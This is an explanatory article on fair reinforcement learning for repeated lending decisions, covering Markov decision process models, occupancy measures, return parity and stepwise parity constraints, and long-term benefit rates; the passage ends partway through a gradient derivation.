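# Fair reinforcement learning under population-level constraints on average reward or return

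## Background: decisions that change the people they are made about

Fair reinforcement learning studies how to train automated systems that make repeated decisions about people, so that they serve their owner well without favouring one group over another. The usual example is a lender that grants or refuses loans year after year to a population whose finances depend partly on its earlier decisions. One family of methods requires that, over a whole run of decisions, the members of each group gain about as much on average as the members of any other. Because this requirement applies to groups rather than individuals, two applicants with similar records may still fare quite differently.

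Most work on fairness in machine learning started from the simpler case of a classifier that sorts a fixed set of people once. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) uses "static fairness" to mean fairness by a preset criterion in an environment that does not change. Lending does not fit this case, because borrowers return with better records if they repay and worse ones if they default.

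### A loan as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, build one for a bank that can grant or deny loans. The state is an applicant's credit standing, written as a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$, roughly the numbers of repayments and defaults on record. The bank estimates the chance of repayment as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the bank grants a loan, repayment raises $\alpha$ by one and default raises $\beta$ by one. Wen and colleagues also let a denial raise $\beta$ by some amount $\tau \ge 0$, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and be less able to repay the next loan. An applicant at $(6, 2)$ has an estimated 75 per cent chance of repaying, which falls to 67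 per cent after a default, or to about 71 per cent after a denial with $\tau = 0.5$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. "Grant whenever the estimate exceeds 70 per cent" is a policy, and so is "grant to everyone with probability one half". Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The system acts, observes the reward and the next state, and shifts towards actions that have led to higher rewards. If the bank already knows the transition probabilities, it can compute a good policy without trials, and the literature on fair reinforcement learning covers that case too.

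What counts as good depends on how one adds up rewards over time. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discounted return of a policy is

$$R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes each step count for a little less than the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 10. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ brings this back to 1. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to one, so the normalised return $(1-\gamma)R^\pi$ is a weighted average of the reward per step, with most of the weight on the early steps.

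The long-run average reward drops the discounting:

$$\bar r^{\,\pi} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

In a process with finitely many states and a fixed policy, this limit exists, and the normalised return approaches it as $\gamma$ goes to 1. For any given $\gamma$, the two can differ widely. Suppose the members of a group receive a loan at each of the first ten steps and never again, and each loan counts as a reward of 1. Their long-run average is zero, but their normalised return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.65. Whether two groups look equal can therefore depend on which measure one uses.

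### The occupancy measure

Nearly all the mathematics of fair policies goes through one object, the occupancy measure. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\Lambda^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These shares are non-negative and sum to one. Every return is linear in them, since

$$R^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Lambda^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

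and the same holds for any other reward function in place of $r$. One only has to multiply the share of time spent on each pair by what that pair pays.

Returns are not linear in the policy itself, because a policy changes both what happens in each state and how often people are in that state, and these two effects multiply. Suppose applicants start in good standing, each loan carries a 20 per cent risk of default, and a default permanently puts the borrower in poor standing. The bank never lends to people in poor standing, and a refusal does not change an applicant's standing. If the bank grants loans to people in good standing with probability $x$, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the occupancy of the pair (good standing, grant) is $x/(1+1.8x)$. This is 0.36 at $x = 1$ and 0.26 at $x = 0.5$. Halving the approval probability therefore cuts discounted lending by only about a quarter, because fewer borrowers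 lose their good standing along the way.

The other fact that matters is the shape of the set of achievable occupancy measures. Let $D(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. Any occupancy measure $\lambda$ satisfies, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a}\lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)D(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

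The share of time in a state equals the share that comes from starting there plus the share that comes from arriving there. Wen and colleagues also prove the converse. Given any non-negative solution $\lambda$ of these equations, the policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')}$$

has exactly $\lambda$ as its occupancy measure (in states that $\lambda$ never visits, any choice will do). The proof turns on discounting: with $\gamma < 1$ the flow equations for a fixed policy have only one solution, so $\lambda$ cannot be anything else.

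When there are finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures are the points that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, and they are bounded because they sum to one. The set is therefore a polytope, which is closed, bounded, convex and flat-sided. Convexity means that any point between two achievable measures is also achievable, though seldom by averaging the two policies. In the toy case, the measure halfway between those of "always grant" and "never grant" comes from a policy that grants with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.5 that averaging the policies would give.

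### Two rewards, not one

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward, but a lending problem has at least two because the bank and the applicant want different things. Wen and colleagues give the bank, as decision-maker, a reward equal to its expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The applicant has a separate "agent reward", which in their example is 1 for receiving a loan and 0 otherwise. The bank maximises the return on its own reward, and the fairness requirement applies to the applicant's reward.

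If one function measured both the lender's reward and the applicants' benefit, equality between groups would mean equal profit from each, which is possible even when one group gets many loans and the other gets few. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, give a less obvious reason to keep the two separate. They show that when the decision-maker's loss counts classification errors, it can fall after deployment because people have become less qualified. An applicant who is now almost certain to default is easy to reject correctly, so the lender's figures improve even though the applicant is worse off.

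### Groups and the two static rules

Fairness between groups can only be defined in the model if the state records which group a person belongs to. With two groups A and B, let $q_j(x)$ be the share of group $j$ that has credit score $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that someone with that score repays, and let $\pi_j(x)$ be the probability that the bank lends to a member of group $j$ with that score. Two rules from research on classification recur throughout the later literature.

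Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group:

$$\sum_x q_A(x)\,\pi_A(x) = \sum_x q_B(x)\,\pi_B(x).$$

Equality of opportunity requires the same lending rate among the people who would repay. That rate, the true positive rate, is

$$\mathrm{TPR}_j = \frac{\sum_x q_j(x)\,p(x)\,\pi_j(x)}{\sum_x q_j(x)\,p(x)}.$$

Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 30 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. Demographic parity requires a bank that lends to 50 people in B to lend to 50 in A, at least 20 of whom will default. Equality of opportunity requires a bank that lends to 50 of the 60 applicants in B who would repay to lend to 25 of the 30 in A. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that both rules can be read as choices about how to measure a decision's effect on the applicant. If every refusal counts as a harm, equalizing average harm across the groups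 gives demographic parity. If only refusing someone who would have repaid counts, it gives a version of equality of opportunity.

### How a static rule can harm the group it protects

Both rules appear to protect disadvantaged groups, but until 2018 the argument that they help these groups over time was largely intuitive. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) tested it in a model with a single round of feedback. A bank lends once, scores change, and the model shows whether the disadvantaged group's average score rose or fell.

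A loan to someone with score $x$ earns the bank $u_+$ if the borrower repays and $u_-$ (a negative number) if not. The borrower's score moves by $c_+$ or $c_-$. The expected change in score is then

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,p(x) + c_-\,(1-p(x)),$$

and the change in group $j$'s mean score is

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x q_j(x)\,\pi_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Liu and colleagues speak of "active harm" when $\Delta\mu_j$ is negative.

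"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. A repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even when that chance is 80 per cent. Borrowers between 67 and 80 per cent would therefore gain from a loan on average, but the bank would rather refuse them. A fairness rule that leads the bank to lend to these borrowers raises their expected scores, as its supporters hope. Below 67 per cent, each further loan lowers the group's expected score. For example, a borrower with an even chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average. If these losses exceed the gains from other loans, the group's average score falls.

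With the four-to-one loss ratio, the expected change in the Black group's mean score was negative under demographic parity, but not under equality of opportunity or plain profit maximisation. This was partly because Black borrowers made up only 18 per cent of the modelled population, so the cheapest way for the bank to equalise lending rates was to stay near the rate that suited the white majority and raise the minority's rate to match. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity causes active harm if the protected group is a small enough part of the population and lending to it at the majority's rate would lower its scores. When they raised the loss ratio to ten to one, the bank lent more cautiously to both groups and the harm disappeared.

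The result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Liu and colleagues show that either rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the score distributions and the stakes. Equality of opportunity, like parity, can make the bank lend too much, but it can also make the bank lend less to the protected group than a pure profit-maximiser would. Profit maximisation never causes active harm in the model, but this relies on the assumption that any loan with positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. If the bank underestimates the protected group's scores, it lends too little to begin with, and the fairness rules help in more cases. A refusal doesn't harm the applicant in this model, but it can in the loan process of Wen and colleagues. I expect the case against static rules to be weaker where refusals do real damage.

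### What happens over many rounds

One round of lending does not show whether the damage accumulates or fades. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated the same lending problem over 100 steps, with borrowers who could return for further loans. According to Srinivasan's *ML-fairness-gym* (2020), a bank under equality of opportunity sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would. More of the group's loans failed, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider than under profit maximisation, but the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Whether the rule hurt or helped depends on whether one measures welfare by credit score or by access to credit, and the simulation cannot determine which measure is right.

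The other finding is that the bank kept true positive rates equal at every step, but the rates over the whole run were unequal. Suppose the bank lends to 50 per cent of good borrowers in both groups in the first year and 90 per cent in both groups in the second. Group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank lends to 68 of 120 good borrowers in group A, or 57 per cent, and 100 of 120 in group B, or 83 per cent. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can arise whenever the groups change size or composition at different times.

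Static fairness rules have worked well in some simulations. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which uses similar credit-score data, equality of opportunity led both groups to good long-run equilibria. Another policy in the paper caused active harm to one group early on, but that group later reached a better position than the advantaged group had started from. Long-run outcomes depend heavily on the assumed dynamics.

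In the lending simulator of *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), people's willingness to apply for loans depends on their group's wealth and past approvals. A default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so the over-lending mechanism of Liu and colleagues cannot operate. Equality of opportunity still failed to close the wealth gap between men and women, which ended at about 1,087, against 1,181 for a lender that ignored fairness. Approval rates became nearly equal early in the run, but men started out wealthier, applied more, and ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. When Palit and colleagues instead penalised the wealth gap, it shrank to about 47, and the lender kept roughly two thirds of the maximum profit.

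Findings like these led researchers to apply fairness requirements to a whole sequence of decisions rather than to each decision separately. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) connect the work of Liu and colleagues to later reinforcement learning research that constrains each group's average reward or return. Wen and colleagues, who also start from Liu and colleagues' result, keep the term demographic parity but apply it to the whole process. Under their definition, the expected individual return must be equal across groups, counting every later effect of each decision.

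## How equal average return between groups is written as a constraint

A lender under this requirement faces a constrained optimisation problem. Among the policies that give both groups about the same over time, it looks for the one that earns it the most:

$$\max_{\pi}\; R^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|G_A^{\pi} - G_B^{\pi}\right| \le \epsilon.$$

$R^\pi$ is the decision-maker's return, here the lender's discounted profit over the whole run under policy $\pi$. $G_z^\pi$ is the expected individual return of group $z$:

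$$G_z^{\pi} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; z_0 = z\right].$$

The individual reward $\rho(s,a)$ is what the applicant gains when the lender takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $z_0$ is the applicant's initial group. The tolerance $\epsilon \ge 0$ is the largest gap that counts as fair. If a loan is worth 1 to the applicant and a refusal 0, $G_z$ is the discounted share of steps at which a member of group $z$ gets a loan.

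Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) named the equal-return constraint "return parity" in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*. Wen and colleagues call it demographic parity, as do Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that solves the constrained problem is called an optimal fair policy.

In the lending example, borrowers who default lose their good standing for ever, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose each loan carries a 20 per cent risk of default in group A and a 40 per cent risk in group B. If the lender approves everyone in good standing and nobody else, $G_A$ is 0.36 and $G_B$ is 0.22, because members of B lose their standing sooner. The gap is 0.14 even though the lender applies the same rule to both groups. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the lender can comply by approving only 74 per cent of the applicants from A who are in good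 standing. With $\epsilon = 0$, that figure falls to 36 per cent. Alternatively, the lender can close the gap completely by leaving its rule for A unchanged and also approving 18 per cent of the applicants from B who are in poor standing. The constraint limits the gap between the groups' returns but not how high or low those returns are, so the lender will pick whichever adjustment costs it least.

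### Three versions of the problem

The three papers agree on this template but fill it in differently.

| | Wen and colleagues | Satija and colleagues | Chi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Endless, discounted | Episodes of $H$ steps, undiscounted | Endless, discounted |
| Group return | Normalised to one step | Sum over the episode | Unnormalised sum |
| Groups | Part of the state; two, with an extension to more | Part of the state; any number, every pair constrained | A separate decision process for each of two groups, with an extension to more |
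| Objective | Decision-maker's return | Decision-maker's return | Population-weighted sum of the groups' own returns |

Wen and colleagues condition on the group of the starting state. In some processes people can change group, for instance when the groups are age brackets, and this choice assigns a person's whole run to the group in which it began. In a separable process, where nobody changes group, the starting group and the current group are the same. One can then read each group's return off the occupancy measure of the whole population:

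$$G_z^{\pi} = \frac{1}{p_z}\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{group } z}\;\sum_a \Lambda^{\pi}(s,a)\,\rho(s,a),$$

where $p_z$ is the group's share of the population. Dividing by $p_z$ turns a group total into an average per member. If B makes up 20 per cent of the population and its members get loans half the time, the double sum gives 0.1, and dividing by 0.2 gives the 0.5 that one wants.

Satija and colleagues object that this formulation forces all groups to share the same transition probabilities. The objection applies to the definition of separability that Wen and colleagues use for their exact algorithm, under which two people with the same record face the same odds whatever their group. It doesn't apply to their definition of parity, which allows any transitions, and one of their examples gives the two groups different ones. The difference matters in the loan process of Satija and colleagues,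 where a refusal can lower the credit score of someone in the disadvantaged group but never of someone in the other group. Shared transition probabilities could represent this only if the state included a person's vulnerability to refusals.

Satija and colleagues write $J_z^\pi$ for a group's expected total reward over an episode and require $|J_i^\pi - J_j^\pi| \le \epsilon$ for every pair of groups. Every pair must be checked because small gaps between neighbours in the ranking can add up. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and returns of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, each neighbouring pair passes, but the outer two groups are 0.2 apart. Group size affects the objective but not the constraint, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a weight of 1 per cent in the average that the lender maximises, but its return must still be within $\epsilon$ of every other group's. Because episodes end, Satija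 and colleagues also let the policy depend on the step, so a lender can follow one rule at the start and another when no future loans are at stake.

Chi and colleagues give each group its own decision process. The processes share states, actions and discount factor, but may differ in starting distribution, transitions and rewards. With $\eta_z$ for the unnormalised return of group $z$ and $w$ for the population share of group A, the problem is

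$$\max_{\pi_A,\pi_B}\; w\,\eta_A^{\pi_A} + (1-w)\,\eta_B^{\pi_B} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\eta_A^{\pi_A}-\eta_B^{\pi_B}| \le \epsilon.$$

Using separate processes is mostly a matter of notation, since a joint process in which nobody changes group splits into separate ones. The main difference is that Chi and colleagues maximise and equalise the same reward. This suits their main example, a recommender system whose owner wants satisfied users in every group, better than it suits lending. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, criticise fairness measures based on the decision-maker's utility because in repeated lending that utility can diverge from the group's. Using the same reward also means that when Chi and colleagues' system closes a gap by lowering the better-off group's return, its own objective falls too. A lender with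 a separate profit function may lose almost nothing by refusing more applicants from group A if their loans were barely profitable.

All three versions let the policy depend on group membership, so two applicants with identical records can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. In the example above, exact parity requires this unless the lender changes how it treats people in poor standing.

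### What the tolerance means

How strict a given $\epsilon$ is depends on the scale of the return. A gap of 0.1 in the normalised return is a gap of 1 in the unnormalised return when $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gap of 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 while keeping $\epsilon = 1$ on the unnormalised scale therefore makes the constraint ten times stricter, because the allowed gap per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. In episodes of $H$ steps, a constant gap of 0.1 per step adds up to $0.1H$.

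The units of the reward matter as much. In their lending simulation, Wen and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$, which allowed the discounted lending rates of the two groups to differ by ten percentage points. A policy that ignored race produced a gap of 42 points. Satija and colleagues used tolerances of 10,000 and 1,000 for simulated running robots, whose groups differed in foot size or friction. They used 0.5 for a maze in which every step cost 0.05. The tolerance of 10,000 was so large that no learner's gap could exceed it, while 0.5 corresponds to about ten extra steps in the maze.

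Wen and colleagues normalise the individual return but not the lender's. This does not change which policy is best, because multiplying the objective by a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But working out how much profit a looser tolerance adds requires first converting one scale into the other.

### Equality of opportunity over time

Return parity compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B. Narrowing the condition on the starting state produces other fairness rules without any other change to the problem. For equality of opportunity, Wen and colleagues add a label $y$ to the state, which records whether a person is qualified, and require

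$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, z_0 = A,\; y_0 = 1\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, z_0 = B,\; y_0 = 1\right].$$

In their loan example, people are qualified if their true chance of repaying reaches a threshold. The lender may treat everyone else as it likes. Satija and colleagues reach the same rule by splitting each group into a qualified and an unqualified part and constraining only the pairs of qualified parts. Constraining the pairs of unqualified parts as well gives equalised odds, another standard rule from research on classification.

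Both papers fix the label at the start of the run, so they can miss refusals of people who qualify later. If someone starts out unqualified, becomes creditworthy after a year, and is then refused for nine years, none of those refusals enters the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) mentions an alternative that follows people's current status. It takes the approval rate among people qualified at each step and weights it by the expected number of qualified people in the group at that step. All nine years of refusals would then count. However, on this measure a lender can be fair in each of two years and unfair over both combined, as with the 57 and 83 per cent in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. Deng and colleagues leave its implementation to future work.

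Wen and colleagues derive a causal rule from the same template. It compares minority applicants with majority applicants for whom a variable such as income is set to the value it would have had if they had belonged to the minority. The comparison then excludes differences that arise through income, so the rule does not require the lender to correct for them, even if minority incomes are lower because of past discrimination.

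### What a population-level constraint leaves open

Because $G_z$ averages over time, later loans can make up for early refusals. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a lender refuses everyone in group B for three years, then approves everyone in it from then on, while approving 72.9 per cent of group A every year. Both groups have a return of 0.729, so the policy satisfies return parity even with zero tolerance. But nobody in group B can borrow for the first three years, and a person who needed a loan in the first year may get little use from one in the fourth.

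Discounting also gives little weight to differences that appear late. At $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the first 22 steps carries less than 10 per cent of the total weight. A lender could treat the groups identically for 22 years, then approve every application from A and none from B for ever, and the gap would still be under 0.1. With a discount factor closer to 1, the same problem arises after more steps.

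Because the constraint averages over people, it also allows unequal treatment within a group. If half the members of B get a loan at every step and the other half never get one, the group's return is 0.5, the same as in a group where everyone gets a loan half the time.

Some of this freedom is useful. Satija and colleagues give the example of a college that keeps admitting students from one group, which encourages that group to apply more and discourages the other. If the college only has to balance its admissions over many cycles, it can favour the under-represented group for a few years to reverse the trend, which a rule requiring equal admission rates every year would forbid.

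### Parity at every time step

Deng and colleagues study the stricter rule. In an episode of $H$ steps, they require

$$\Pr{}_{\pi}(a_h = 1 \mid A) = \Pr{}_{\pi}(a_h = 1 \mid B) \quad \text{for every } h = 1,\dots,H,$$

where $a_h = 1$ means approval at step $h$. For equality of opportunity, they condition both sides on being qualified at that step. The decision-maker still maximises its reward over the whole episode, so it plans ahead, but it can no longer trade an early refusal for a later approval.

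If individual reward consists only of approval, parity at every step implies return parity, because each group's return is the sum of the same terms. The three-year example shows that returns can be equal without parity at every step. For equality of opportunity, neither condition implies the other, because Simpson's paradox can arise here too. Parity at every step also does not remove the harm that Liu and colleagues found. Deng and colleagues attribute that harm to a mismatch between the lender's reward and people's well-being, which a constraint on approval rates does not fix.

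Deng and colleagues' algorithm estimates transitions and rewards by counting what happens to people. Before each update, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried, then computes the best policy whose estimated gap at each step stays within a small allowance that shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that, with high probability and after enough episodes, the reward lost relative to the best stepwise-fair policy and the average violation of the constraint are each at most proportional to $k^{-1/3}$ in episode $k$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting either bound to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as many episodes. People in early episodes may face considerably more unfairness than people in later ones.

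These guarantees require strong assumptions. Every state must be reachable from every other in a single step, with at least some fixed probability, whichever action the decision-maker takes. The loan process of Wen and colleagues violates this because one repayment or default changes a record by one entry. The best fair policy must also give every action a positive probability for every observable record, so the theorem does not cover a lender whose best fair policy always refuses people with the lowest score.

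Computing each policy is also hard. The lender sees a person's score but not whether that person would repay, so two people with the same score must have the same chance of approval even if only one is qualified. This condition is quadratic in the occupancy measures, and Deng and colleagues note that problems of this type are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. They used a commercial solver with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. In simulations with American credit scores and eight-step episodes, they reported less unfairness at a given level of reward than when they only penalised violations. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), does not make this claim. It reports that the violation settles at a stable level and varies less between runs than with the penalty method.

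### Never favouring the worse action

An earlier proposal does without groups altogether. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, forbid a learning system to favour an action that is worse for the decision-maker in the long run. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after, and let $L(a \mid s)$ be the probability with which the learner currently picks $a$. The rule is

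$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; L(a \mid s) \ge L(a' \mid s),$$

for all states and all pairs of actions, in every round, with high probability. In hiring, an action might be to recruit from a certain pool of applicants. A firm may then prefer one pool to another only if that pool really is better for its long-term productivity, and it must treat equally good pools equally. The rule applies during learning too, because Jabbari and colleagues worry that forgiving unfairness while a system learns could badly mistreat the people it learns from.

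This protection makes learning extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of $n$ states, where the action "right" moves the learner one state further and "left" returns it to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last state gives 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, and a fair learner must always choose between them with equal probability. If it gives 1, going right is better. The learner can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose left and right with equal probability. With 21 states, it needs 20 "rights" in a row, which takes about two million steps on average, whereas a learner without the fairness rule could get there in 20.

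When only one of $k$ actions leads onward, the number of steps grows like $k^n$. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only polynomially many steps in $n$. Most efficient learning algorithms achieve this by favouring options they know little about, which the rule prohibits.

Allowing small differences in probability barely helps. If the learner may favour a worse action by up to $\alpha$ in probability, the base of the exponential drops from $k$ to $k/(1+k\alpha)$, or from 2 to about 1.67 for two actions and $\alpha = 0.1$. Forbidding the learner from favouring an action only when its long-term value is lower by more than $\alpha$ works better, because distant rewards that discounting has made negligible no longer restrict the learner. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this version that is polynomial in the number of states, but the time still grows roughly like $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$,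 and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. For two actions, this factor is about a thousand at $\gamma = 0.9$ and more than $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Despite its drawbacks, the rule guarantees less equality than return parity does. Jabbari and colleagues concede that it permits a form of "conditional discrimination", in which a firm favours group A whenever A's applicants are better and picks at random whenever B's are. It also allows a lender to refuse every member of a group whose loans lose money. The rule limits how the decision-maker may treat individual options more strictly than return parity does, but it doesn't constrain how much each group receives.

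The two approaches also differ in what remains to be done after learning. An unconstrained optimal policy picks only actions with the highest $Q^*$, so if it splits ties evenly, it already satisfies the rule of Jabbari and colleagues never to favour a worse action. As Wen and colleagues observe, finding the best fair policy under that rule is therefore trivial once the dynamics are known. Return parity compares groups on a different reward from the one the decision-maker maximises, so the most profitable policy can easily violate it. If the lender in the first example earns most by approving everyone in good standing and nobody else, its most profitable policy has a gap of 0.14. Under a tolerance of 0.1, the lender would have to give up that policy and look for the best fair one, if any exists, even if it knew every transition probability.

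## Which quantity is averaged, and whether it can be measured

Return parity can hold under one choice of individual reward and fail badly under another. Suppose a lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, while a repayment raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. The lender makes 100 loans in group A, where 80 borrowers repay, and 300 in group B, where 180 repay, for a profit of 60 from each group. If the groups are the same size, profit per person is equal, but B gets three times as many loans per person. Credit scores rise by a total of 3,000 points in A and fall by 4,500 in B.

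Blandin and Kash measure a group's benefit separately from the lender's utility because a default costs the lender and the borrower different amounts. They measure benefit by the group's "qualification", which in lending is its credit score or chance of repayment.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, distinguish fairness in actions, such as equal approval rates, from fairness in outcomes. A job-training programme can admit two groups at the same rate and still help one of them less, for instance because its members more often lack transport or have relatives to care for. In the paper's data from one such programme, one demographic group was nearly 20 per cent less likely than another to secure an internship.

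### A reward with three parts

Blandin and Kash train the decision-maker on a weighted sum of three rewards:

$$\lambda_D\, r_t + \lambda_Q\left(Y^A_{t+1} + Y^B_{t+1}\right) + \lambda_F\left(1 + |\Delta_t| - |\Delta_{t+1}|\right).$$

Here $r_t$ is the lender's profit at step $t$, $Y^z_t$ is the qualification of group $z$, and $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two groups' qualifications, summed over all steps so far. The last term is larger when the accumulated difference shrinks. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this sum, but the state has to include $\Delta_t$, which can make the problem too large to solve.

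A policy harms a group, on their definition, if the group's expected qualification over the run is lower than under the policy that maximises profit alone. They prove that when $\lambda_Q = \lambda_F$, the best policy does no harm to the group that fares worse under profit maximisation. Writing $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the groups' total qualifications, the reason is the identity

$$y_A + y_B - |y_A - y_B| = 2\min(y_A, y_B).$$

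With equal weights, the second and third parts together reward only the lower of the two totals. A policy that lowered this minimum below its level under profit maximisation would score worse on these parts and could not compensate with higher profit, because no policy earns more than the profit-maximising one. If $\lambda_Q \ge \lambda_F$, at least one group is not harmed. If the groups are already equal under profit maximisation, neither is harmed when $\lambda_Q \le \lambda_F$.

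This guarantee is weaker than "no harm" suggests. Its baseline is the profit-maximising policy, so a group that fares badly under that policy may fare no better under the guarantee. The proof treats $y_A$ and $y_B$ as expected values for each group, but in the experiments they are the scores of individual simulated borrowers, so the third part penalises the average size of the gap between two borrowers. The gap between borrowers can be large even when the group averages are equal, and a policy that narrows it could lower the weaker group's average.

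The experiments are small, with two rounds of lending, three possible credit scores, and three versions of how scores respond. In the harshest version, repaying a loan exhausts the disadvantaged borrowers' savings, so their scores fall even when they repay. Blandin and Kash compared their method with a profit-maximiser under an equality-of-opportunity constraint adapted from Wen and colleagues, with a tolerance of 0.05. The constrained lender lowered both groups' average scores in all three versions. Blandin and Kash's method, with a weight of 1 on each of its three parts, raised both averages in every version. In the harshest version, it also cost the lender less profit than maximising the lower group's score alone. The method handles only two groups and needs a qualification score, which may be hard to define outside fields like lending.

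### Approvals per year and approvals per application

Even after the reward is chosen, the average of yearly rates can differ from the overall rate, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a lender approves 10 of 100 applications from group A in the first year and 1 of 1 in the second, while it approves 55 of 100 from group B in each year. The average of the yearly approval rates is 0.55 for both groups. Over the two years, however, the lender approves 11 of 101 applications from A, or 0.11, and 110 of 200 from B, or 0.55.

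Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, call the second kind of figure the long-term benefit rate. It is a group's total supply divided by its total demand:

$$B_z^\pi = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t S_z(s_t,a_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t D_z(s_t,a_t)\right]}.$$

In lending, the supply $S_z$ is the number of approvals and the demand $D_z$ is the number of applications. Counting only applicants who would repay turns the rate into a long-term version of equality of opportunity.

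Xu and colleagues object to averaging yearly rates because it gives people different weights depending on when they apply. In the example, one more approval for A in the first year would raise its mean rate by 0.005, while the single approval in the second year contributes 0.5. A lender that wants to look fair at little expense can therefore refuse A's applicants when there are many and approve them when there are few. They call this "temporal discrimination".

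They count the definitions of Wen and colleagues and of Chi and colleagues among those with this fault. This is correct if the reward at each step is the group's approval rate at that step. But return parity can also use each individual's return, including years when they don't apply. If group A has 100 members throughout, they receive 11 loans in 200 person-years, an undiscounted return of 0.055 per person per year. If group B also has 100 members, its return is 0.55, so return parity would detect the gap.

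The real difference is that return parity then divides by the number of people, while the long-term benefit rate divides by the number of applications. This matters when refusals discourage people from applying. If members of A had made only 20 applications over the two years, the same 11 approvals would give a benefit rate of 0.55, equal to B's. The simulation by Palit and colleagues produced a gap of this kind between men and women. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rate ignores the level of demand, and show how to add a term to the objective that keeps demand from becoming too high or too low.

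Training a policy on a ratio takes an extra step. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases an expected sum of rewards, and a ratio of two sums isn't itself such a sum. Writing $S$ and $D$ for a group's expected total supply and demand, the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla\!\left(\frac{S}{D}\right) = \frac{1}{D}\left(\nabla S - \frac{S}{D}\,\nabla D\right).$$

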